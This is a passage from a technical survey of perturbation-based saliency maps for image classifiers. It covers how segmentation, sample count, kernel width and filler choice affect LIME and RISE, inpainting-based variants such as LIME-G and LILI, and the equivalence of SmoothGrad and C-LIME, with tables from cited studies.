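When occlusion, RISE and LIME use the same regions, filler and score, they differ only in the last column. Covert and colleagues show that LIME's fit, without its penalty, can reproduce the other summaries. It gives occlusion's drops if only the full image and the masks that hide a single region have weight, Banzhaf values if all masks have equal weight, and Shapley values with the KernelSHAP weights. Reproducing RISE also requires adding the mean score and rescaling.

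The choice of output is also independent of the other two. LossSHAP, for example, computes Shapley values for the model's error on the correct label instead of for its prediction. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow, the snow would have a positive value in a map for "wolf" but a negative value in a LossSHAP map, where positive means that a region made the prediction more accurate. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods for their experiments by combining the three choices in new ways.

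Two published methods often differ in several of these choices at once. If default LIME and KernelSHAP give different maps for the same image, the cause may be the filler rather than the Shapley weights. Testing this requires running both with the same regions and filler.

According to Sarpong and Commey, asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually makes no sense, because the answer depends on which set of rules one prefers. This is true of the choice between an occlusion drop and a Shapley value. But once the regions, filler, score and summary are fixed, each region has a correct number, and a map made with too few masks can miss it. Two RISE maps that differ only in their random seed estimate the same numbers, so any disagreement between them is sampling error.

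### What one number per region leaves out

The maps for the AND and OR models look much the same at p = 1/2, although B and C need each other in one and replace each other in the other. The missing information is their interaction. For two regions i and j, it is

f(both visible) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither)

averaged over the states of the other regions. For B and C, this is +0.6 in the AND model and −0.8 in the OR model. A positive interaction means that the regions do more together than separately, and a negative one means that they overlap.

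Marichal and Mathonet show that R squared is the share of the variation in the score that comes from regions acting individually, and interactions account for the rest. In the AND model at p = 1/2, the variance of 0.0775 splits into 0.01 from A, 0.0225 each from B and C, and 0.0225 from the pair BC. A linear surrogate can capture all but the last part, so its R squared is 0.71. A low R squared shows that regions interact but not which ones. Comparing maps made with two keep probabilities can suggest which ones, because the coefficients of B and C change and that of A doesn't. This comparison can fail if a region works together with one neighbour and overlaps equally with another, because the two changes then cancel.

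In one of Marichal and Mathonet's examples, a majority detector returns 1 if at least two of three regions are visible. Each region's coefficient is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 1/2 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Hiding one region of the full image or revealing one region of a hidden image doesn't change the output, so both one-at-a-time methods give a blank map even though the output depends on all three regions. The interaction between any two regions is 1 − 2p, so an explanation that listed every pair at p = 1/2 would report no interaction. Both regions are needed when the third is hidden, but either is enough when the third is visible, and these two effects cancel when the cases have equal weight.

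Interactions are important in models that compare two inputs. In one example from Baniecki and colleagues, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in a caption and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". A saliency map could have highlighted both the word and the patch, but it couldn't have shown that the network was matching them.

They tested this limitation with collages of four ImageNet photographs and captions naming one to four of the objects. Their measure is the share of an explanation's total strength that connects or separates words and patches correctly, and random numbers would score 0.25. All the explanations in this table are for the same version of CLIP, with results averaged over 500 inputs:

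| Explanation | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Surrogate with pairs, Shapley version | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Surrogate with pairs, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The test scores links between words and patches, so it favours explanations that contain pairs over a plain list of numbers, which has no links. The result is better evidence that single numbers can't represent these links than that they are inaccurate estimates of what they are meant to measure.

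Including pairs greatly increases the number of coefficients to estimate. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 word pieces together have 25,425 possible pairs, so Baniecki and colleagues often keep only the 72 most important parts, which leaves 2,556 pairs. Adding p times the sum of a region's pair interactions to its own coefficient still gives an ordinary saliency map. In the OR model, B and C each have a coefficient of 0.8, and their interaction is −0.8, so at p = 1/2 each again gets 0.4.

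## How much do segmentation, sample count and kernel width change the map?

Segmentation probably changes a LIME map more than sample count or kernel width does, because it determines which image regions the weights refer to. The sample count only controls random error. The default kernel width has almost no effect on photographs, although a much narrower kernel can ruin the fit. In RISE, the grid size and the keep probability have similar roles.

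### Segmentation

Segmentation determines how many regions LIME uses and which pixels it hides together. Redrawing the regions can reverse a ranking without any change to the model. In the AND model, LIME with equal weights gives 0.2 to A and 0.3 each to B and C. Suppose a finer segmentation cuts B into two halves and the model requires both to be visible. Three regions must now be visible together, so each gets a quarter of 0.6, or 0.15, and A ranks first.

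| Regions in the AND model | A | Each of the others that matter | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C merged | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| original | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| B cut in half | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Merging B and C raises R squared to 1 because the model's only interaction is now within a single region, where the surrogate doesn't have to represent it. So high local fidelity may just mean that the regions are coarse.

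Coarse regions also make LIME's ranking of regions more stable between runs. With equal weights and half the regions hidden, the random error of a LIME coefficient is about 2s/√n, where n is the number of samples and s is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. Smaller regions usually have smaller coefficients, so the same error is more likely to change their order. At the extreme, an image with only one region gets the same ranking every time, but the map can't show which part of the image matters.

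In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured these effects on scanned pages. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 pages from RVL-CDIP, a dataset with 16 document categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confuses. They compared two superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC (which groups pixels into compact patches by colour and position), with regions designed for documents: the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, a regular grid, and combinations of the two. They filled hidden regions with black and fitted a linear surrogate without a penalty.

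They repeated LIME on each page with new random masks and computed the rank correlation between runs. They also tested the maps by deletion and insertion. Deletion hides regions from most to least important and averages the model's score along the way. Insertion starts with everything hidden and reveals regions in the same order, again averaging the score. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

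| Segmentation | Correlation between runs | R squared | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, 10 × 10 grid elsewhere | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
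| Text boxes, 30 × 10 grid elsewhere | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the good results for text boxes to how well they fit the page's structure. The number of regions seems to matter at least as much for stability. The plain 4 × 4 grid, drawn without regard to the text, was the most stable, while refining the grid around the same text boxes from 10 × 10 to 30 × 10 lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.62. Pages with more regions also needed more samples before their maps became stable.

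R squared rose slightly with a finer grid, but the maps became less stable, as we would expect if the extra coefficients were fitting noise. The same may be true of quickshift, which has a higher R squared than SLIC but a much lower correlation between runs.

The insertion and deletion scores are hard to compare across rows because the segmentation determines which parts of the page the test can hide. Treating the rest of the page as one more region, with the text boxes unchanged, cut the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18 and raised the deletion score from 0.03 to 0.36. Quickshift's low deletion score also isn't good evidence for its maps. Its insertion score of 0.08 means the network had almost no confidence in the correct class until nearly the whole page was visible. Hiding regions in almost any order would therefore probably have given a low deletion score.

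Segmenting pages into text boxes helped expose a shortcut. Earlier research had found that many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes that reveal the category, and that networks rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of predictions. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. LIME with SLIC segments ranked it in the top five on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39.

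This is a serious failure for anyone using LIME to find shortcuts, but the comparison covers only pages where LIME had already found the code using text boxes, so it doesn't measure how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss. Telnoff and colleagues suggest that SLIC merges the code with the background, which dilutes its importance. This explanation is also doubtful, because a LIME coefficient belongs to the whole region and, as with the shape detector, can be just as large when only a corner of the region matters. A likelier cause is that SLIC cuts the code into several superpixels, which would lower the coefficients in the same way as cutting B in half.

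### Sample count

More samples reduce the random error but don't change the quantity that LIME estimates. For the OR model, s is 0.2, so the error in each coefficient is about 0.033 with 150 samples (Xplique's default), 0.013 with 1,000 (the original code's default) and 0.006 with 5,000 (DIANNA's default). B and C have coefficients of 0.4, so any of these counts would be enough to distinguish them from D.

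Coefficients are harder to estimate for a photograph with 60 regions, the average for quickshift in Garreau and Mardaoui's ImageNet experiments. If hiding all the regions lowers the score by 0.8 and each contributes equally, each coefficient is about 0.013. If the surrogate's errors are typically 0.14, the random error in each coefficient with 1,000 samples is 0.009, or two thirds of an average coefficient. A few regions with large coefficients would still rank highest, but the order of the rest would be mostly chance.

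Garreau and Mardaoui's worst-case bound on the number of samples LIME needs exceeds 10⁴⁰ even for 60 regions. It isn't a practical guide, because it covers every possible bounded score and depends very pessimistically on kernel width. With the default kernel, every sample's weight is at least e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, and most weights are near 0.5.

Repeated runs on photographs give a more useful estimate. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME with its default settings ten times on each of 100 photographs, keeping the superpixels fixed. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.889. For ten runs, this corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs. That is fairly stable, and much higher than quickshift's 0.43 on documents.

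LIME may be less stable than this in ordinary use because its segmentation also depends on a random seed. According to LIME's documentation, this seed is random unless the user sets it, so two default runs can divide the same photograph differently.

### Kernel width

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, blame LIME's instability on its weights. They write the weight of a sample as

π = exp(−h / σ²)

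where h is the number of hidden regions. At σ = 0.25, each hidden region multiplies the weight by e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. If half of 20 regions are hidden, the weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰.

Among 1,000 random masks of 20 regions, the one that hides the fewest typically hides about three. It gets the largest weight, but that weight is only about 10⁻²¹. With weights this small, the squared errors contribute almost nothing to LIME's fit, so the ridge penalty pushes every coefficient towards zero. The ranking of regions then depends on the few masks that hide the fewest.

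The test used 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each. Two runs were compared by the Jaccard index of their 20 highest-ranked regions, which is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either list. At σ = 0.25, the index for LIME was only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, meaning that two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 regions. R squared was close to zero. Giving all samples equal weight made LIME more stable. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because the fit still depends on a few masks.

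The remedy is to build the weights into the sampling. If every hidden region multiplies the weight by some factor r, then weighting masks drawn at p = 1/2 is equivalent to drawing unweighted masks with a keep probability of

1 / (1 + r)

Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial. It produced stable maps with 200 to 400 samples at σ = 0.25. They also propose GLIME-Gauss, which adds random noise to the image, much as SmoothGrad does, instead of hiding regions, so it needs no replacement value.

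The GLIME paper also proves sample bounds for LIME and GLIME-Binomial. With 20 regions and σ = 0.25, the main factors in the bounds multiply to about 10¹¹⁵ for LIME and 10³⁴ for GLIME-Binomial. The bounds don't establish the paper's conclusion that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster, because each gives a number of samples that is enough without showing that fewer would fail.

GLIME-Binomial's stability at σ = 0.25 is also less impressive than it looks, because the published formula keeps each region with probability 0.9999999. With 60 regions, only about one sample in 150,000 would hide anything, so a run of 1,000 samples would almost always consist of 1,000 copies of the original photograph. With no differences between samples to fit, such a run gives the same result every time. With enough samples, the map would approach an occlusion map, which records the drop in score when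 each region is hidden alone and takes only 61 runs of the model to compute exactly.

Default image LIME doesn't have the near-zero sample weights that GLIME is meant to fix. With the default cosine kernel that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, a sample with half its regions hidden keeps a weight of about 0.50, however many regions there are. According to the implementation appendix of *GLIME*, its experiments used L2 distance with a width of 0.25, which is the default for cosine distance. With those settings, a sample with half of 20 regions hidden would have a negligible weight, about 10⁻⁷⁰, or 10⁻³⁵ with the halved exponent in the public code.

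The default kernel has little effect. With 60 regions and about half of them hidden, hiding one more lowers the weight by roughly 5%, so r is about 0.95 and the equivalent keep probability is 0.51. In the AND model, increasing the keep probability from 0.50 to 0.51 raises B's coefficient only from 0.30 to 0.31. Default image LIME is therefore hardly local, and its map describes how the model responds when about half the photograph is missing.

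*GLIME*'s σ = 5 setting is the closest to the default code, since both correspond to a keep probability of 0.51. At this setting, removing the weights or the penalty made little difference to LIME. GLIME-Binomial's Jaccard index rose from 0.49 with 128 samples to 0.66 with 1,024. At 0.66, two runs share about 16 of their top 20 regions. Default LIME is probably about as stable, and its remaining instability is ordinary sampling error.

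In a study with only ten participants, people rated GLIME's maps as closer than LIME's to their own understanding of correct predictions (3.37 vs. 2.96 out of 5). For incorrect predictions, they found GLIME's maps more helpful (3.42 vs. 2.33). These ratings are evidence that people find GLIME's maps more plausible, but they don't test whether the maps are more faithful to the model.

Changing the distance function without changing the kernel width can still make the weights vanish. According to Xplique's documentation, the width must grow with the size of the input, or all the weights may be close to zero and the result may be poor or NaN.

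GLIME's central advice is also sound for people who want a local map. It is much easier to draw masks at a keep probability of p = 0.9 and weight them equally than to draw them at p = 1/2 and reweight them. In an image with 60 regions, masks drawn at p = 0.9 hide six on average. Among masks drawn at p = 1/2, only about one in 20 billion hides six or fewer, so reweighting 1,000 of them cannot produce the same map.

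### Grid size and keep probability in RISE

*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* tested how often RISE maps converge. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it made three maps, each from a separate, independent set of 32,768 masks, about four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues used for the same type of network. With a 7 × 7 grid and p = 0.5, the three maps agreed closely enough to count as converged for only 389 photographs.

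That figure depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold. The researchers set it at the most common distance between maps, so many photographs were bound to fail. But they confirmed by eye that it gave sensible results, and the failures are hard to dismiss completely. For one photograph of goldfish, the three maps were visibly different at p = 0.5, and the distances between them never came near the threshold.

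The goldfish maps did converge at p = 0.1, even though the noise that a constant score produces is three times as large there as at p = 0.5. This could happen if the network needs only a small part of the image, because its score would then be high for nearly every mask at p = 0.5, and the masks would reveal little about where the evidence is. In the OR model, which behaves like this, B stands out from an irrelevant region about twice as clearly, relative to the noise, at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.5. In the AND model, it stands out only about a third as clearly at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.5. Lowering p may therefore help with redundant evidence and hurt when several regions have to be visible together.

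The researchers also tried grids from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 on two photographs of dogs. Finer grids separated the individual dogs better in both photographs, but made the map less stable for one and more stable for the other. The best grid size may therefore depend on the image.

### Small changes to the image

The tests above repeat a method on the same image with new random samples. A map can also change when the image itself changes slightly, for example through compression. A method without randomness, such as Grad-CAM, always gives the same map for the same image, but small changes to the image can still change its map substantially. LIME's maps for two versions of an image also differ because of sampling error, unless the number of samples is very large, and quickshift may divide the two versions into different superpixels.

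In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) tested how stable four methods are when the image changes: LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based method related to Shapley values. They used four networks and about 70,000 images from three datasets. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it by half, added noise or compressed it heavily.

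FASS compares two maps only if the network's top class is the same for both images. This filter makes sense because a map explains a particular prediction, so we would expect a new prediction to have a different map. However, the filter ignores the probability of the top class, so it keeps an image even if that probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3.

The FASS score averages three numbers: the similarity of the maps' spatial patterns, the rank correlation of their pixels, and the overlap of their 100 highest values. On ImageNet, the results were:

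| Method | Spatial similarity | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | FASS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

FASS rescales rank correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation. LIME's 0.58 therefore corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.16, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar read it as a sign that the order of importance survives fairly well. Grad-CAM's rank correlation is about 0.93.

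The scoring probably favours Grad-CAM. After an image is rotated or shifted, FASS compares the maps pixel by pixel without realigning them, so a map that correctly follows an object loses points. Grad-CAM's smooth map, made from a 7 × 7 grid, loses fewer than a detailed one. The top-100 overlap doesn't suit LIME, because every pixel in a superpixel has the same value. With about 100 superpixels per image, the top 100 pixels usually cover only an arbitrary part of one superpixel.

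The reported effects of the filter are also inconsistent. FASS reports that 63% of ImageNet pairs passed, averaged over all networks and changes. But even the highest figures it gives for each type of change, on any network and dataset, would allow an average of at most 41%. The networks also had no extra training for the other two datasets, and for one of them they had a new output layer, so many of their predictions there may have been close to arbitrary. The methods ranked the same on all three datasets, which is some evidence that Grad-CAM's maps change less than LIME's, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

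Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out that neither kind of stability implies faithfulness. A method that always highlights the same irrelevant pixels would be perfectly stable. A faithful map should also change if the altered image makes the network rely on different evidence.

### What to report with a map

*bLIMEy* (Sokol et al., 2019) points out that with random sampling, only a fixed seed guarantees the same explanation every time. But a fixed seed doesn't reduce the sampling error, so readers also need to know how much the map changes with other seeds.

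A report of a LIME or RISE map should state:

- the software package and its version, and the exact score, including the class and whether it is a probability or a raw number
- the segmentation algorithm with its settings and seed, and the number of regions it produced, or the grid size for RISE
- the number of masks, the keep probability and the replacement value
- for LIME, the distance, the kernel width and the penalty, along with the weight of a sample that has half its regions hidden
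- for LIME, R squared, preferably measured on masks that the fit did not use
- the correlation between maps made with different seeds, and whether the regions stayed the same.

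## What should replace the hidden parts of the image?

No replacement value is neutral, so the best choice depends on what the user wants to compare the image with. Plain colours, blur and noise take little computation, but they can leave some of the evidence in place or add patterns that affect the model's output. Content from a generative model looks more natural, but it may include the evidence that the mask was meant to hide.

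### Importance is relative to the filler

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that you can delete a word from a sentence, but you have to replace hidden pixels with other values before a convolutional network can process the image. Every importance score therefore compares a region with the particular filler that replaces it.

Suppose a model's score is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the brightness of the sky, and a photograph has a uniform sky with a brightness of 0.7. The score is 0.66, and the effect of hiding the sky depends on the filler:

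| Replacement value | Brightness | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| The sky's mean colour | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0 |
| White | 1 | 0.90 | −0.24 |

All four drops are correct, but the zero would appear for any model, because filling a uniform patch with its mean colour gives back the original image. LIME fills with the mean colour by default. A real sky is nearly uniform, so its LIME coefficient will be close to zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

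### Colours, blur and noise

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares the weaknesses of seven fills. Black erases both colour and structure, but it leaves a flat, unnatural patch that can itself affect the model. Black also changes little when the hidden object is dark, so the comparison includes white as well.

A common compromise is to fill the hidden parts with the average colour of the training images, a shade of grey. According to *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024), the original RISE code does this. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that a pixel already close to the average barely changes, so its information may survive.

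Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, also tried blur and noise, looking for changes that resemble natural imaging effects. Blur avoids hard edges, but Covert and colleagues object that it doesn't really remove the hidden pixels, because the blurred region still depends on them. Blur barely changes large, smooth objects such as mountains. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, blurred 2,000 photographs completely, and the classifier still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess. A blurred region can therefore look unimportant just because the network still recognises it.

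Noise destroys the content more thoroughly but adds its own fine detail. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), Chang, Creager and colleagues suspect that artifacts from simple fills falsely trigger the edge filters in a network's early layers.

Agarwal and Nguyen compared four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They covered only the bird and checked how often a classifier, Inception-v3, still named the right species:

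| Fill | Correct |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated content | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

They take low accuracy as a sign that the fill removed the bird's features, which would make noise the best choice. But accuracy also falls if the fill itself causes the network to make errors, and this test can't distinguish the two causes. Some accuracy should probably remain even after perfect removal, because the background can help identify the species.

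For each image, Tokas and colleagues try all seven fills and use a separate vision-language model to pick the one that best removes the concept being tested, such as a smile. This should reduce obvious failures, but the numbers for two images may then be relative to different fills.

### Masks that look like objects

Masking can also add evidence for a class. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with a grey filler on 200 photographs, making 500 masked copies of each. The classifier's top prediction for about a fifth of the copies was jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a frilly mushroom). When Jain and colleagues blacked out small squares covering half of each image, the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, similarly shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A map for "jigsaw puzzle" could therefore give many regions negative numbers simply because hiding them makes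 the image look more like a puzzle.

For most other classes, the added pattern lowers the score. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs, the network gave the class "freight car" a probability of 0.83. A grey square over part of the car lowered this to 0.39. Greying out pieces of the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. Filling the same pieces with generated content had a smaller effect, so the grey itself probably caused much of the drop, though the network may also have used the background to some extent.

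Occlusion maps have this problem too. Across 1,000 photographs, a grey square placed entirely outside the box around the object changed the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a square of generated content. The grey square therefore tends to make a large area around the object look important.

### Do the maps describe behaviour on real images?

These failures illustrate a more general problem. A classifier learns from complete photographs, and this training does little to ensure that it responds sensibly to one with half the pixels blacked out. Chang and colleagues therefore argue that maps made with simple fills measure how the classifier responds to images outside its training distribution. A model can behave differently on these images than on real ones, in which case the map misrepresents how it classifies real images.

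Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias, and they found a lot of it in ResNet-50. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. They also made LIME maps with eight different filler colours and found that the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours agreed little more than those of random maps.

Some disagreement between the maps is legitimate, since each fill colour defines a different comparison. Sampling error probably also contributed, because the experiment used only 1,000 masked copies to fit 196 patches. But strong evidence in the photograph should stand out against most colours, so agreement this low suggests that the maps depend more on the filler than on the image. The bias was weaker when the patches were very large, so maps with a few big regions may be less affected. Tests that check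 a map by deleting pixels have the same problem. Researchers designed the evaluation methods ROAR, ROAD and AIM to address it.

### Models that tolerate missing parts

The objection is weaker for a model that has seen masked images in training. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, and masking then changed its predictions much less. LIME's maps for the retrained network also clearly beat random maps in a deletion test, while its maps for the original network did not. Covert and colleagues explain that such a model learns to treat the filler as a sign that something is missing, rather than as a black object. However, the map describes the retrained network, which may rely on different evidence from the original.

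Vision transformers can do without filler. They cut an image into patches, convert each into a token that records its content and position, and process the tokens as a set. The set can be any size, so a patch can be hidden by dropping its token. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class, even with large parts of the image missing. It also handled blacked-out pixels better than ResNet-50 did, though not as well as it handled dropped tokens.

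Dropping tokens requires changing how the model runs, so black-box access is no longer enough. Regions must also follow the patch grid. If a superpixel covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole patch, which hides slightly more than intended.

Blacking out pixels can distort the predictions of some transformers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained one to detect brain tumours in scans. When they blacked out irrelevant patches of one scan, the prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. This shows that using a transformer isn't enough by itself to avoid the problem, though it doesn't contradict the results for dropped tokens.

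Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheap correction that leaves the network unchanged. If v is the list of raw class outputs for a masked image, they replace it with

W v + b

where they choose the matrix W and the vector b so that predictions on masked images match those on the full images as closely as possible. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the image hidden, because the bias grows with that fraction. On the brain scans, LIME's top-ranked regions were then better at preserving the original prediction by themselves.

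The correction adjusts only the class outputs, so it can undo a general bias towards predicting "healthy" but can't recover evidence that the network missed. The measure of bias compares only how often the model predicts each class with and without masking, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If masking made the model classify half the tumour scans as healthy and an equal number of healthy scans as tumours, the measured bias would be zero.

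### LIME-G: filling the hole with a generative model

Another approach is to make the masked images look real. Ideally, the score for a partly hidden image would be the average score over everything that could plausibly be in the hidden part:

E[ f(X) | visible part of X = visible part of x ]

Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the rules of probability. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so in practice an inpainting model, a network trained to fill holes in images, generates plausible content for the hidden parts.

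Agarwal and Nguyen added such a model, DeepFill, to LIME, changing only the filler, and called the result LIME-G. They tested it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 photographs of places. In a deletion test, where a lower score is better, LIME-G scored 0.117 on ImageNet, compared with 0.136 for ordinary LIME and 0.208 for random maps. The test filled deleted pixels with grey, as ordinary LIME did in this study, so it probably didn't favour LIME-G. LIME-G also matched hand-drawn boxes around the objects slightly better, with an error of 26.6% instead of 28.1%, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

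LIME-G's maps also changed less between random seeds. Agarwal and Nguyen explain this with a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog. The classifier gave nearly every grey-masked copy a kuvasz probability close to zero, so LIME had almost no variation to fit. The inpainted copies mostly kept a high probability unless the mask covered the dog's eye, so LIME-G consistently highlighted the eye.

### LILI: a better generator and wider masks

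Lindl and colleagues updated this idea in 2026 with LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), which uses a newer inpainting model, LaMa, and extends each hidden region by a few pixels. They illustrate the need for it with a photograph of a plaster. The plaster ranked first in LILI's map but in none of the maps made with eight fixed fillers, which included black, the region's mean colour and the colours of neighbouring regions. They chose the photograph because default LIME fails on it, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

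For the main comparison, they explained predictions of the InceptionV3 network on ImageNet photographs:

| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | region's mean colour | DeepFill | LaMa |
| Distance from real images (FID) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Agreement between runs (Kendall's W) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Saliency metric, best mean | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Seconds per map | 4.4 | 8.7 to 9.2 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

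FID compares the internal activations a network produces for real and altered images, and lower values mean the two sets are more alike. LILI's masked copies were by far the most realistic on this measure, while LIME-G's were less realistic than copies masked with plain patches of colour.

Ordinary LIME's ranking of the top ten regions was the most stable as measured by Kendall's W, the opposite of what Agarwal and Nguyen found. This may be because Agarwal and Nguyen filled hidden regions with grey, which often pushed the score to nearly zero, whereas filling a region with its own mean colour preserves more of the picture. The two studies also used different classifiers, sample counts and measures of stability.

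Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons why inpainting makes maps less stable. The content painted into a region depends on which other regions are hidden, so the same region can be filled differently in each copy of the image. The extended masks also overlap neighbouring regions. Both effects create interactions that a linear surrogate can't represent.

The evidence that LILI is more faithful comes from a single test, the saliency metric. It crops the image to the smallest rectangle containing the most important regions, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. The result is

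log(crop's share of the image, at least 0.05) − log(probability)

so a small crop that the classifier still recognises gets a low, good value. LILI's advantage over LIME is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. This is a modest gain, measured on only 100 photographs whose individual results varied widely. The value for LILI is also the best of four mask extensions tried on those photographs. Moreover, the metric penalises a correct map if the evidence lies in opposite corners, since the rectangle has to include everything in between.

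### When the generator restores the evidence

An inpainting model fills the hole with whatever probably belongs there, which may be the object that the mask has hidden. In one of Lindl and colleagues' examples, the mask covered three rose hips but left thin traces of them around its edge, and LaMa used these traces to paint the rose hips back in. Extending the mask by eight pixels removed the traces, and the classifier's confidence then dropped sharply.

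A low FID is therefore not enough to show that a filler is good. A generator that restored every hidden object perfectly would have a low FID, but the classifier's score would never change, so the saliency map would be blank.

Wider masks don't help when the generator can infer what is hidden from the rest of the picture. Suppose a classifier ignores the cow and scores "cow" at 0.9 if there is grass and 0.1 if there isn't. Suppose the generator always paints grass around a visible cow, but never when both the cow and the grass are hidden.

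| Visible | Score with grey filler | Score with generated filler |
|---|---|---|
| cow and grass | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| cow only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| grass only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the hidden parts are filled with grey, LIME with equal weights gives the grass 0.8 and the cow 0, which correctly describes the classifier. When the generator fills them, the same classifier behaves like the OR model, so LIME gives the cow and the grass 0.4 each, and occlusion gives both zero. The map now also reflects the generator's learned association between cows and grass, so a user looking for this kind of shortcut in the classifier could miss it.

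Generators also make mistakes. When Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill to fill in the area around a visible bird, it added feathers and beaks to the background. This matters for LIME because its masks typically hide about half the image, including much of the background. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) also criticises generative fills for regularising too strongly, which roughly means favouring typical content over the full range of possibilities.

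Generated content is most useful when the user knows what should appear in place of the hidden part. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. If a doctor wants to know whether a lesion caused a model's diagnosis, healthy tissue is a much better comparison than a black square.

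## When do perturbation maps and gradient-based maps agree?

Perturbation maps and gradient-based maps agree when they measure the effect of the same changes to the image. SmoothGrad matches one version of LIME exactly if both add the same random noise to the pixels. Ordinary image LIME hides whole regions instead. Its maps resemble those of Integrated Gradients but don't match them exactly, and the resemblance is weaker for deeper networks. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either map is wrong.

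### An exact match

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares SmoothGrad with C-LIME (Continuous LIME). Both methods add Gaussian noise to copies of the image, but C-LIME uses only the model's scores for those copies, not its gradients. It fits a linear surrogate with one coefficient per pixel, and the coefficients form the saliency map.

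They prove that the two maps converge to the same numbers as the number of noisy copies grows. If a is a noisy copy and the noise in each pixel is independent with standard deviation σ, the number for pixel i satisfies

E[ ∂f/∂aᵢ ] = Cov( aᵢ, f(a) ) / σ²

The left side is SmoothGrad and the right side is C-LIME. If the noise is correlated between pixels, multiplication by the inverse of its covariance matrix replaces the division by σ².

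The proof is easiest to follow with a single pixel of value x. The right side is the standard formula for the slope of a least-squares line, the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. The left side equals it because of Stein's lemma, which follows from the shape of the Gaussian curve. The density p(a) of the noisy values has the derivative

p′(a) = −(a − x) · p(a) / σ²

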